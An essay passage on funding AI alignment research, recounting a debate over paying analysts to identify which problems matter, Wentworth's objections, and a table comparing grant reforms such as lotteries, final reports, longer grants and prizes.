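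### Paying people to work out which problems matter

In a 2026 online debate, one alignment researcher argued that funders should pay for more analysis of which problems need solving. People do this work in their spare time, while writing grant applications, or inside funding bodies and AI companies. They have little reason to publish their thinking, and grant applicants have an incentive to make their projects sound important. The researcher guessed that such analysis receives about 0.1% of alignment funding. The idea came from a donor who might have given more if it had been clearer what was useful.

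Under the proposal, analysts would predict how very powerful AI is likely to be built and deployed, then work out which research would help under those conditions. The proposal's main example of a group already funded for similar work is the AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed forecasts. The researcher disclosed an interest, having recently done much of this kind of work.

Wentworth replied that moving to such general questions is one of the most common ways people avoid the hard parts of alignment. He argued that it feels easier only because vague ideas face fewer concrete tests, and that someone who can't stay focused on a hard problem won't make useful progress on deciding how to solve the field's problems either.

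The proposer answered that many researchers disagree about what the hard parts are, and that careful analysis could make them clearer. Wentworth doubted that anyone had yet managed to explain the hard parts to people who didn't already partly understand them. But he thought it reasonable to pay people who already show some understanding to write a few posts explaining more. He would not hire recent graduates of a training programme for the job. By the end, the two mostly agreed about whom to fund.

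This is a problem for funders, because those who can't judge a theory proposal will also struggle to judge who understands the hard parts. Another participant thought the clearest evidence comes from trying an idea and seeing where it fails, which is a good reason to record failures. A careful person who couldn't solve any of the problems could still count attempts, trace old grants and check whether the published theorem answers the original question. Wentworth's objection is therefore much weaker against this kind of analysis than against essays about strategy.

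### Choosing among the reforms

Each reform addresses a different distortion, and a small field would pay for it in a different way:

| Reform | Distortion it could reduce | Main cost to a small field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial lottery | Funders reject good theory because they can't rank it | Discards some of what the few expert reviewers know |
| Final reports | Failed attempts disappear | Takes perhaps 12 hours per grant and delays some pay |
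| Longer grants | People leave hard problems that yield no early results | Supports fewer people and makes a poor choice last longer |
| Prizes | Theorists receive credit for answering an easier question, and refutations earn little | Makes researchers pay for failed attempts |
| Analysis of priorities | Visible successes decide where the money goes | May take the best theorists away from the problems |

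Requiring final reports is the easiest first step for an alignment funder. It works as well for ten grants as for a thousand, and the funder can add the requirement to its next contract without changing how it chooses projects.
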